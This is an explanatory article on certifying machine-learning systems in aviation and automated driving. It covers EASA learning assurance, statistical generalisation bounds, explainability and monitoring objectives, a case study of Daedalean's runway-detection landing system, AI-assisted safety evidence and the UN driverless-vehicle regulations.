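EASA defines learning assurance as the planned work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, handle inputs that were not in its training data (generalisation) and keep working in difficult conditions (robustness).

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through larger and larger tests. Learning assurance turns the V into a W. The first half runs down through the data requirements and training, then back up through tests of the trained model. In the second half, engineers implement that model in software or hardware for the aircraft and test it again.

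Suppose a supplier builds a camera system that marks other aircraft on the pilot's display, and the safety assessment puts it at level C. The supplier first defines the operational design domain (ODD). EASA separates the conditions for the whole system, such as daylight flight below 10,000 feet, from the more detailed ones for the learned component, such as haze, the sun's position and the size of the other aircraft in the image. Some of these conditions depend on each other, as when a low sun matters most if the camera points towards it.

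The ODD determines what data the supplier needs. The images must cover the whole domain, represent it fairly, and be correctly labeled. The supplier must also divide them into three separate sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to compare versions during development, and the test set to evaluate the finished network. "Validation" here has little to do with what certifiers mean by the term.

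Covering the whole ODD is difficult. If the supplier describes the ODD with five conditions and divides each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations. A million images would average ten per combination, but most flights take place in ordinary weather, so many combinations would have no images. The supplier must either find images for the important gaps or exclude those conditions from the ODD.

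Training takes place on the ground, and the supplier freezes the network before approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the supplier must identify the training hardware and software, but has to qualify them (formally show they are trustworthy) only if the safety argument relies on them. Relying on tests of the finished network is usually better.

Those tests have to support a claim about images that nobody has collected yet. Objective LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in testing. One simple limit, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any error rate. If a network has error rate e on n independent test images, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

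e + √(ln(20)/2n).

With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images, although tighter formulas give the same margin with fewer images when errors are rare.

The formula assumes that the test images are independent. If the 10,000 images are video frames from 20 encounters, neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the test may provide little more information than 20 independent images would. The margin would then be 27 points. The formula also assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the real flights. If developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on the test set, the limit no longer holds, so an assessor should ask how often they used that set.

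The European research project MLEAP worked on generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness. EASA calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable". The evidence is also weakest on these topics, and EASA's 2025 proposal still limits how critical a learned system may be.

Next, the supplier converts the network to run on the flight computer, and must document each conversion and show that it does not make the network worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers can judge whether the converted software still matches the trained model only after integrating it into the larger system.

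Finally, the verification itself has to be checked. EASA calls this "verification of verification" and covers it with three objectives, for the data, the learning and the implementation. An assessor might find, for example, that the developers tested for haze as planned but took all the hazy images on the same afternoon.

EASA also says how much of this work the applicant must repeat when reusing an approved model. The checks on the verification process itself always apply, and the rest broadly follow the pattern below.

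| Change | Data work | Training and model tests | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New location, such as another airport | Repeat for the new conditions | Keep the training set-up, repeat the tests | Repeat almost all |
| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New version of the training software | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| New flight computer | Keep | Keep | Repeat |

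This gives suppliers a good reason to keep orderly records. A company can move its network to a new computer without retraining it if it can show exactly which data and software produced the network; otherwise, it may have to start over. The same applies to a supplier that further trains someone else's network, since EASA also expects control over the original model's documents and version.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

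EASA distinguishes the explanations that developers, certifiers and investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need. Developers and investigators want as much detail as possible about how the network behaves, so they can find errors and reconstruct accidents. EASA expects this kind of explanation at every AI level.

Pilots and controllers need explanations they can use while working. At Level 1A, EASA requires nothing beyond the existing rules for cockpit displays, because a better traffic display does not change the pilot's job. From Level 1B, users need a reason to accept or reject the system's suggestions. EASA drops the explanation requirement at Level 3B because there is no user, so investigators of the most autonomous aircraft would depend entirely on its records.

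Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover these operational explanations. If a Level 1B advisory system suggests diverting to another airport, its explanation might show the pilot that it gave runway length more weight than flight time, and which weather report it used. An experienced pilot may want less detail than a new one, and in an emergency a long explanation could do harm. A system that can lower the landing gear by itself should alert the crew beforehand, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. But when a decision must be made within seconds, EASA sees no benefit in explaining it at the time, and the explanation can come later.

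EASA also expects explanations to help build the user's trust, but only as one factor among several, such as the user's experience with the system. Some explanations, such as a warning of a malfunction, will not increase that trust.

### Checking objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09

The first nine objectives concern developers, certifiers and investigators. The checks in the last column are suggestions and do not come from EASA.

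| Objective | What the applicant must provide | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | A list of the people, other than end users, who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Look for missing groups, such as maintenance engineers |
| EXP-02 | A description of what they need explained | Give an investigator an imaginary accident and see which questions remain open |
| EXP-03 | Methods for explaining the network or its individual outputs | Plant a fault in a copy of the network and see whether the methods reveal it |
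| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | Compare stated confidence with actual accuracy on new data |
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs are within the ODD | Supply images from both sides of the boundary and count missed and false alarms |
| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs stay within performance limits | Insert wrong outputs |
| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence is high enough | Supply difficult images and see whether the monitor responds |
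| EXP-08 | A record of what these three monitors found | Trigger each monitor, then look for the event in the recording |
| EXP-09 | The means to record and retrieve the data that explain the system's behaviour | Replay a recorded flight through the archived network and compare the outputs |

A network's confidence is one of the easier things to check. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 independent detections, about 900 should be right. If only 850 are, the network is almost certainly overconfident. The assessor should repeat the comparison for each important condition, because underconfidence in clear air and overconfidence in haze can cancel out in the average.

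ODD monitoring is harder. An aircraft can measure its altitude, but it may have no instrument for haze, so the monitor would have to estimate haze from the same images the network uses. EASA also wants the monitor to cover the distribution of inputs as well as their range. One hazy image may be acceptable, but a month of haze could mean that the aircraft is operating in a different mix of conditions from that in the training data. A single image can't show this, so part of the check must use data from many flights.

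The output monitor has a more basic limitation, because there is no correct answer available in flight to compare the network's output with. The monitor can reject a detection if the aircraft seems to jump two miles in a tenth of a second. But if the network misses an aircraft completely, there may be no output to check. A supplier who presents this monitor as protection against missed aircraft should have to explain what else would detect them.

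EXP-09 is the main requirement for auditability, and EASA describes three uses for the recordings it requires. The airline uses them to monitor the safety of its operations, the applicant to look for unexpected behaviour or gradual changes in the inputs, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents. Only the last use requires a crash-protected recorder. Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and the memory must keep its contents for a long time without power. The applicant must also supply the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a human-readable form.

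The recording must let investigators accurately reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. This could be expensive for a camera system, because ten images a second at one megabyte each come to 36 gigabytes an hour, in memory that must survive a crash. A supplier might prefer to record only the outputs, but if the network reported no aircraft, investigators could not tell from the outputs whether one was visible. The recording may also need to include what the crew did and said, because an accident can result from a misunderstanding between the pilot and a system that was working as designed.

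### Saliency maps as evidence

For EXP-03, EASA's examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and describes explainability as an area of current research, so a map that highlights the other aircraft may offer only limited reassurance.

The main question about a saliency map is whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually used. The simplest kind measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can be misleading even in a tiny example. Suppose a network calculates its score for "aircraft present" from the contrast x between the aircraft and the sky:

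score = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 2, a slight change in contrast does not affect the score, so the map leaves the aircraft blank, even though the score would fall to 0 without the aircraft.

An assessor can test whether a saliency map is faithful to the network. One way is to cover the highlighted pixels and see whether the score falls further than it does after covering a random area of the same size. This test is imperfect because a photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself. Another way is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the method cannot be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods have failed this second test.

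Even a faithful map shows only which parts of the image affected the network's output. It might highlight the aircraft without showing whether the network responds to the aircraft's shape or to any dark spot against the sky, including a bird.

Saliency maps are useful for finding faults. If a map highlights a scratch on the lens, engineers can investigate it. But many sensible-looking maps do not show that the network has no such faults, and EASA lists "absence of unintended behaviours" among its goals for these explanations. An assessor should therefore accept the maps as a debugging aid and look for other evidence of safety.

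The same problem affects explanations for pilots. Objective EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that these explanations are valid, but Issue 2 suggests no method for doing so. A plausible but wrong explanation could be worse than none, because it might persuade a pilot to accept a bad suggestion.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to explain how a system works, and allows applicants to deal with the remaining risk by other means, such as runtime assurance. EASA's position seems more workable for neural networks that process camera images, since a strict reading of the pilots' demand would exclude nearly all of them. But it could allow the approval of a system that nobody fully understands.

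### The industry standard and the American approach

ED-324, the joint industry standard known in the United States as ARP6983, is meant to give suppliers an agreed way to show that they meet EASA's objectives. It uses the same W-shaped process and idea of learning assurance as EASA. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE does not expect to publish the supporting reports, including one on use cases, until June 2027.

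Following ED-324 would not satisfy all of EASA's objectives. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, so an applicant would still have to work out what to explain to pilots. The two texts also set slightly different limits on criticality. Both stop at level C for aircraft, but for air traffic control equipment, which has its own scales, the 2025 draft goes one step higher than EASA's Issue 2 allows.

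EASA wants the standard in time to support its new rules. The FAA has a different complaint. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it thinks the draft pays too much attention to the development process and too little to the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the properties it wants applicants to write requirements for and then demonstrate:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the data;
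- what it does inside and outside its ODD;
- how large its errors are likely to be in use;
- how much confidence its output deserves;
- how strongly it reacts to small changes in its input;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The two authorities differ because EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for using existing rules wherever possible, starting with less critical functions, and approving "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, before "learning" ones, which keep changing. When a project raises a new question, the applicant and the FAA agree on an answer in a document called an issue paper.

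Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser went through this process. Collins first described the network and its ODD, the training data and methods, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements. An issue paper gives that applicant a clear answer fairly early, but another supplier may not get the same one.

The FAA has a point about the finished model, because a supplier can follow every step of a process and still end up with a poor network. At levels C and D, measuring a network's errors is also often practical, unlike measuring the one-in-a-billion failure rates of the most critical functions. But EASA's attention to process is justified too, because measurements are only as reliable as the test data, and an assessor cannot judge that data without knowing where it came from and how the developers used it.

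Much of the evidence would serve both the FAA and EASA, since each asks about confidence, robustness and coverage of the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise suppliers to design components that can meet the stricter requirement on each point. They also want the two agencies to accept each other's findings under the agencies' existing safety agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would benefit directly because a supplier may otherwise have to certify the same network twice.

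## A visual landing system: how a supplier builds its evidence

Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, took one camera system to both EASA and the FAA. The system finds a runway in its images and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. It was the main example in the first of two joint studies with EASA, called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), which set out the W-shaped process. Daedalean then applied that process to a prototype for the FAA and flew the prototype in Florida.

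*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the FAA project. Balduzzi and colleagues worked for Daedalean, so this is a supplier's own account, and they say the project's scope and confidentiality kept it from being a full certification exercise. But the account is detailed enough to show where an assessor would object.

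### What the system is for

The camera takes six images a second. One neural network searches each full image for runways. A second network receives a small crop around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape, including the point where its edges would meet in the distance and the angle between them. Ordinary software turns those numbers into the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the positions over time.

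The supplier first states the intended function, which is to guide a light aircraft from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, in daylight and good visibility, through a pilot's display or an autopilot. An assessor can then see how much authority the system has and which failures matter. The end point needs attention because the prototype kept giving guidance until touchdown, a phase the analysis leaves out, and some pilots will use the guidance if it stays on the screen after 0.3 miles.

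The next step is the ODD, which requires an approach angle of 2.5 to 8 degrees, the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility of more than 4 km, and a hard runway with clear markings. The supplier's claims apply within these limits, but the visibility limit refers to what a human observer can see. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure, so its evening images from Florida were darker than the view from the cockpit.

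The data requirements partly deal with this by setting limits on the images, such as brightness between 30 and 140 and sharpness above 4.5. Anyone can check whether an image meets these limits, but the limits are hard to justify. If the developers chose 4.5 because the network works well above it, somebody still has to find out how often images from real approaches in haze fall below it.

### Many images, few runways

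Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. People marked the runway in every real image by hand, at about 20 seconds each, or some 1,100 hours in total. The developers inspected a sample from each batch of labels and could accept or reject the batch, but not correct it. This separation shows some care, but mistakes remained, including a wrong label that made a correct network output look like one of the network's worst errors.

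An approach lasts about 90 seconds and produces 540 images, so 200,000 images amount to only about 370 approaches. An assessor would therefore want to know how the developers separated the training images from the test images. Daedalean made several validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The table compares the errors on these sets in locating the near end of the runway, using an example from one training run.

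| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded by 1 image in 20 (pixels) | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

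The first row is the least informative, because the network may have trained on an image taken a fraction of a second earlier. On new runways the median error is more than ten times larger. The last column, which matters even more, shows the share of errors that fall within the uncertainty the network outputs with each estimate. That share should be about 68%, but on new runways it is only 27%, so the network is most overconfident where it performs worst. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it memorised some aspects of the training runways and needs further development.

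Daedalean left out the final test set because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The developers used the validation images instead, and they acknowledge that a real certification project would need a carefully designed test set.

### How far the results generalise

For the generalisation estimate, Balduzzi and colleagues use a guarantee that, like Hoeffding's inequality, assumes that the samples are independent and come from the conditions of use.

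The difficulty is deciding what counts as one sample. If the supplier claims that the system works on any properly marked runway, the relevant sample is a runway. Suppose the network performed acceptably at 14 out of 14 randomly chosen airports it had never seen. The supplier could claim with 95% confidence only that the network would fail at fewer than about one airport in five. Two million more images from the same 14 airports would not improve that figure. The supplier could instead ask for approval for a list of named runways and collect data at each one, which would make the product less useful but the claim much easier to defend.

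The developers also checked whether the network relied on the wrong parts of the image. They blurred small squares of each image and measured how far the estimated position moved. Blurring leaves the image closer to the training data than a grey patch would. The estimate depended mostly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon, which is reassuring. At Buochs, however, the surroundings affected the estimate more as the aircraft came closer.

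### From one image to one landing

Passengers care about failures per landing, while a test set measures errors per image. Suppose the network gets the runway badly wrong in one image out of 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad image among the 540 in an approach would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁴⁰ ≈ 42%.

One bad image does little harm if the filter ignores it. Suppose the filter fails only when six images in a row, or one second's worth, are bad. Such a sequence could start at 535 places in the approach, so the chance of a failure is at most

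535 × 0.001⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶,

or about one landing in two quadrillion. Nobody should believe this number. Whatever spoils one image, such as glare or an odd-looking runway, is usually still there a sixth of a second later.

Now suppose the error rate is the same but the errors come in runs that last 30 images, or five seconds, on average. A landing averages 0.54 bad images, and therefore 0.54 / 30 = 0.018 runs, so about one landing in 55 includes a run. If every bad image has the same one-in-30 chance of being the last in its run, then (29/30)⁵, or 84%, of runs reach six images. The filter now fails on about one landing in 65. Correlation reduces the share of landings with any bad image from 42% to about 2%, but it also removes nearly all the benefit of the filter.

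A slower filter helps a little. One that failed only after ten seconds of bad images would do so on about one landing in 400. But it would also respond slowly when the aircraft really did drift off course, and at 70 knots an aircraft covers 360 metres in ten seconds.

Daedalean used a Kalman filter, which combines each new estimate with a prediction of how the aircraft should be moving. The standard version assumes that successive measurement errors are independent. Averaging 30 measurements makes the typical error about 5.5 times smaller if their errors are independent, but no smaller if the errors are identical, so the filter can greatly understate its uncertainty when errors persist. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed how long errors persist. An assessor should ask for that analysis separately for glare, haze and unfamiliar runways, because errors can be brief on average even if a few last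 very long.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor is meant to detect inputs unlike those the developers planned for, so that the system can withhold its guidance. Daedalean designed two kinds. The first is ordinary software that checks the aircraft's rough position and the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. The second uses four copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights. Each copy estimates the runway's shape and the uncertainty of that estimate. The monitor rejects the image if the combined uncertainty, which increases when the copies disagree, is too large.

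If the monitor's threshold is set to reject the most uncertain 1% of normal images, it will raise about five false alarms per landing. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more strange images through.

The four copies also learned from the same images, so they may agree on the same wrong answer. In validation, the stated uncertainties were much too small on new runways, which is a concern because the second monitor depends on them. The supplier should therefore test the monitor on images that were not used to design it, and report how many bad estimates it misses.

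### The safety assessment

The safety assessment connects these errors to possible harm. Balduzzi and colleagues list five kinds of failure: detecting a runway that is not there, missing a real one, losing track of it, finding it too late, and giving the wrong position. They then analyze two of the most serious cases, guidance that is wrong and guidance that fails, both without warning. For each, they use a fault tree, which traces a dangerous outcome back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

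Wrong guidance can come from the runway database as well as from the network. A single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one further away, so the system looks up the runway's width in the database. If the database gave 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, every distance and height would come out about 6% too low. A smaller error of this kind occurred in Florida.

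The width error also exposes a gap in an otherwise clever safeguard. The display draws the network's estimate of the runway's outline over the camera image, so a pilot can see whether it fits without knowing anything about neural networks. But the width affects only the scale, so the outline would still fit even though the height was wrong. The assessor should therefore check that the fault tree does not count the pilot's view of the outline as protection against database errors.

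*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case. It presents safety arguments, prepared for the FAA, about a hypothetical level A system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The arguments rest on three "Overarching Properties": the specification describes what people want, the product meets the specification, and anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The paper reports promising results, but nobody has yet had to produce the evidence for a real system at that level.

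A smaller study suggests that building this kind of argument can reveal problems that a list of objectives misses. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied both approaches to a network that identifies aircraft lights from their electrical behaviour. They met key EASA objectives, though many did not apply because the guidance focuses on human users. The Overarching Properties helped them find several defeaters in the network technology they used.

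### Tools and records

Daedalean trained its networks on graphics processors with TensorFlow, a widely used software package. The developers reduced the need to qualify these tools by testing the converted network again on the flight hardware, but this works only if the testing tools work correctly. A bug in the program that compares the network's output with the labels could cause every later check to miss a fault, so an assessor would want that program qualified first.

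The flight computer was a separate problem. The prototype used a commercial graphics processor and Linux, and Daedalean never intended the prototype's software to satisfy DO-178C. A CoDANN appendix on whether graphics processors could meet the European guidance for avionics hardware stayed confidential until January 2024, according to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024).

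The configuration records are the strongest part of the package. Daedalean stored each flight recording, set of labels, dataset and trained network in an archive whose contents nobody could edit or delete. Every item carried a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and the hashes of the items it came from, so an investigator could trace the network in the aircraft back to the original flights. The archive also recorded the version and settings of each automated tool.

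Even so, the hashes used MD5, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate forgery, because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. Balduzzi and colleagues say that anyone can use the records to recreate the output of an automated step exactly. An assessor could ask them to test this by repeating a training run, because rounding on graphics processors can differ from run to run.

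### The flights, and what became of the company

The flight tests took place on 31 March 2021 in a modified Cessna with FAA staff on board. Balduzzi and colleagues report eighteen approaches and say that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. On one runway that was not in the training data, the system worked in two of four approaches. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system flagged its estimates as too uncertain and gave no guidance. It worked on all three approaches to another new runway, despite severe glare.

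Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The out-of-distribution monitor is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it was unfinished and switched off. According to the paper, the system gave useful guidance when a runway was barely visible at dusk, while the FAA pilots reported that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. The developers had nothing better than GPS to compare the system with, and they assumed GPS could be wrong by 10 metres.

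The flights were useful for finding faults but could not establish a failure rate. Even eighteen perfect approaches would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on less than about 15% of approaches.

The conclusions of the CoDANN studies were similarly limited. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the first study found neural networks in safety-critical avionics technically feasible. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) says that the two studies together covered every step of the W-shaped process, but warns readers not to expect any future approval on the basis of this work. EASA used the landing system as an example in its first guidance on machine learning and classed it at Level 1A.

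There is no public sign that either authority has approved the landing system. Daedalean and Avidyne, an avionics manufacturer, had planned to sell pilot-assistance products for existing light aircraft and helicopters, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. But the August 2025 announcement of Daedalean's sale still called its software "certifiable", according to ASDNews' *Destinus Acquires Daedalean to Expand Artificial Intelligence Capabilities in Flight Systems* (2025).

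Destinus, a drone maker, bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million) in cash and shares. The purchase was complete by January 2026, according to *Destinus Buying Daedalean For CHF 180 Million To Advance Aviation-Grade AI* (Chowdhry, 2026). Destinus's founder, Mikhail Kokorich, told MergerLinks (2025) that the technology would go into interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, and that work on civil aviation would continue. The record-keeping would transfer easily to those products, but most of the test results would not, because a missile has a different function and ODD.

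### Evidence that AI helps to produce

Much of a supplier's package consists of documents that have to agree with one another, and a language model can draft them quickly. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to draft failure analyses and safety cases for cars. Because a language model may invent facts, they consider it unacceptable on its own and would tie each draft to a database that links requirements, tests and clauses of the standards. They have not tested the idea. Such a database could expose a reference to a test that never took place, but it would be less likely to reveal that a real test does not support the claim, for example if a supplier cited results from random images as evidence about new runways.

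Asking a second model to review the draft may not help much. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even across providers. As with successive camera images, a second reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the first adds little. A human signature has limits too. Tan also cites research in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when the AI explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

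Writing proofs is a better use of AI, because a sound checking program can confirm a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. As with ACAS Xu, the weak point is the statement being proved. Suppose the landing system's requirement is "give no guidance when the position is unreliable", and an AI model translates this as "give no guidance when the reported uncertainty exceeds a limit". A proof of the second statement could be correct, but on a new runway the network may report a small uncertainty for a position that is badly wrong. The system would then satisfy the proved property and still mislead the pilot.

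Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, avoid language models for this translation, noting that earlier attempts had limited accuracy. In their method, engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English, and fixed templates turn it into a formal property. Verification tools then check the property and insert the result into the assurance case. The paper applies the method to several robots, including a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The results concern a model of the control software, so someone must also show that the real code behaves like the model.

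Tan tested a set of acceptance rules, fixed beforehand, on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that defined the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, and Tan accepted it on that basis. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same with a finer calculation grid, so under the rules the result went to an engineer instead of being passed. Tan does not claim that the part is safe or certified, but an assessor would want to see this refusal to accept a favourable number without supporting evidence.

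Tan's framework also allows AI drafts to be accepted on statistical evidence when no exact check exists. If experts found no errors in 300 independent drafts that had passed the acceptance rule, the supplier could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such drafts are wrong. That claim applies only to the same model, settings and kind of task, so the supplier has to start a new count when the vendor updates the model.

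Automatic updating could help with software that changes often. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that rewrites parts of a safety argument whenever certain formal properties or their results change, demonstrated on a robot that inspects nuclear storage sites. Engineers still have to link the results of one of the two verification methods by hand. A later version is planned to reopen a claim when monitoring shows that one of its assumptions has failed, but so far only the part that works before the robot enters service exists. Reopening claims is the most valuable part of the plan, because a tool that only kept the documents consistent could make an argument look current after its evidence had expired.

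For a landing system, software could rerun every image test overnight after each retraining. Suppose the supplier has 10,000 independent test images and decides in advance to test 50 versions of the network on them. The margin of error that covers all 50 versions is

√(ln(20 × 50) / 20,000) ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

compared with 1.2 for a single version, which is a modest price. But the limit no longer holds if the developers use each night's results to decide what to change next. The supplier then needs new images, and for a claim about new runways it has to fly to more of them.

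## The UN rules for driverless vehicles

EASA keeps neural networks out of the most critical aircraft functions, but road vehicle regulators have set no such limit. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two sets of rules for cars that drive themselves while nobody inside watches the road. They cover any automated driving system that does all the driving within its ODD, even if it sometimes asks a person to take over. Manufacturers face the same requirements whether the system is hand-written code or one large neural network.

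### One set of requirements, two legal systems

The forum needed two texts because its members have signed different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The two texts have largely the same technical content.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
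| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may write into its own law |
| Takes effect | About the end of January 2027 | When a country adopts it nationally |

The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' expected entry into force at about a month after the vote, which was too early for this Regulation.

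Regulation No. 185 uses type approval. An authority examines the manufacturer's evidence for a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the approval covers every vehicle of that type. In principle, a manufacturer that wins approval in Germany can sell the same car in Japan without a second examination. This mutual recognition is harder to arrange for driving than for headlamps because traffic rules differ between countries, and the drafting group has listed the recognition provisions for review.

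The United States voted for the global regulation, but the law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the country "almost certainly will not" adopt it into domestic law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal law requires safety standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine whether it complies. A requirement that vehicles be free of "unreasonable risk" gives manufacturers nothing definite to measure.

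The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began separate work on performance requirements in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Until it finishes, no federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. No federal official has to read a safety case before a vehicle carries passengers, unless the vehicle needs an exemption, for example because it has no driver's controls. The agency relies instead on crash reports, which companies must file. It received 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025.

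China's delegate told the drafting committee that a national rule would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN working papers.

### What the manufacturer must show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that it was done. The system has to cover development, production and service, including parts from suppliers. If an engineer reports that the cameras misread lane markings on wet roads, for example, an auditor should be able to find out who received the report, what they decided, and whether the fix reached the cars already in use.

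The safety case then argues that this particular system is free of unreasonable risk within its ODD. It must cover ordinary driving, dangerous situations that other people cause, and failures of the system's parts. Somebody independent must review it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most of the cars sold in the United States, pointed out that the draft did not say whether that person may work for the manufacturer.

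The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A manufacturer can simulate a child running out from behind a van a million times, which would be impossible on a track and unacceptable on a street. But a simulated crossing is evidence only if the simulator behaves like the real car and street, so the rules also require evidence about the simulator. The draft called for information about the qualifications of the simulator's operators, which the Alliance considers far too prescriptive.

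After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events to the authorities. The Alliance objects that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Real injuries are also too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has presented research on warning signs such as following too closely, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best measure scored 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for comparing fleets but would make a poor alarm, because crashes are so rare that nearly all the alarms would come from normal driving.

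Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data about its automated driving, protect the data from tampering, and make it available in a standard format. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret the data.

None of this requires anyone to understand how a learned component reaches its decisions. In October 2026 Japan raised concerns about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from seeing the road to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues and discussing whether such systems need their own requirements before amending the rules. For now, a manufacturer could record every image and command from an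 end-to-end system, making it easy to audit, and still be unable to explain its decisions, as with the first imaginary car in the opening section.

### Measuring a "competent and careful" driver

The draft requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the draft gives no number for this standard, and the Alliance says nobody can currently measure it.

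A British proposal for the accompanying guidance would let the manufacturer choose the method, but the manufacturer would have to explain it and allow for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two kinds of approach, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

A reference driver is a simple mathematical model of a good human driver. An older UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, includes one for when another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

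Suppose the other car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) more slowly and holds its speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the reference driver brakes, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres at full braking:

11.5 + 5.5 + 3.9 ≈ 21 metres.

If another car cuts in 25 metres ahead, the reference driver avoids it, so the automated system must too. At 15 metres, even the reference driver would crash, and the system may be excused for a collision.

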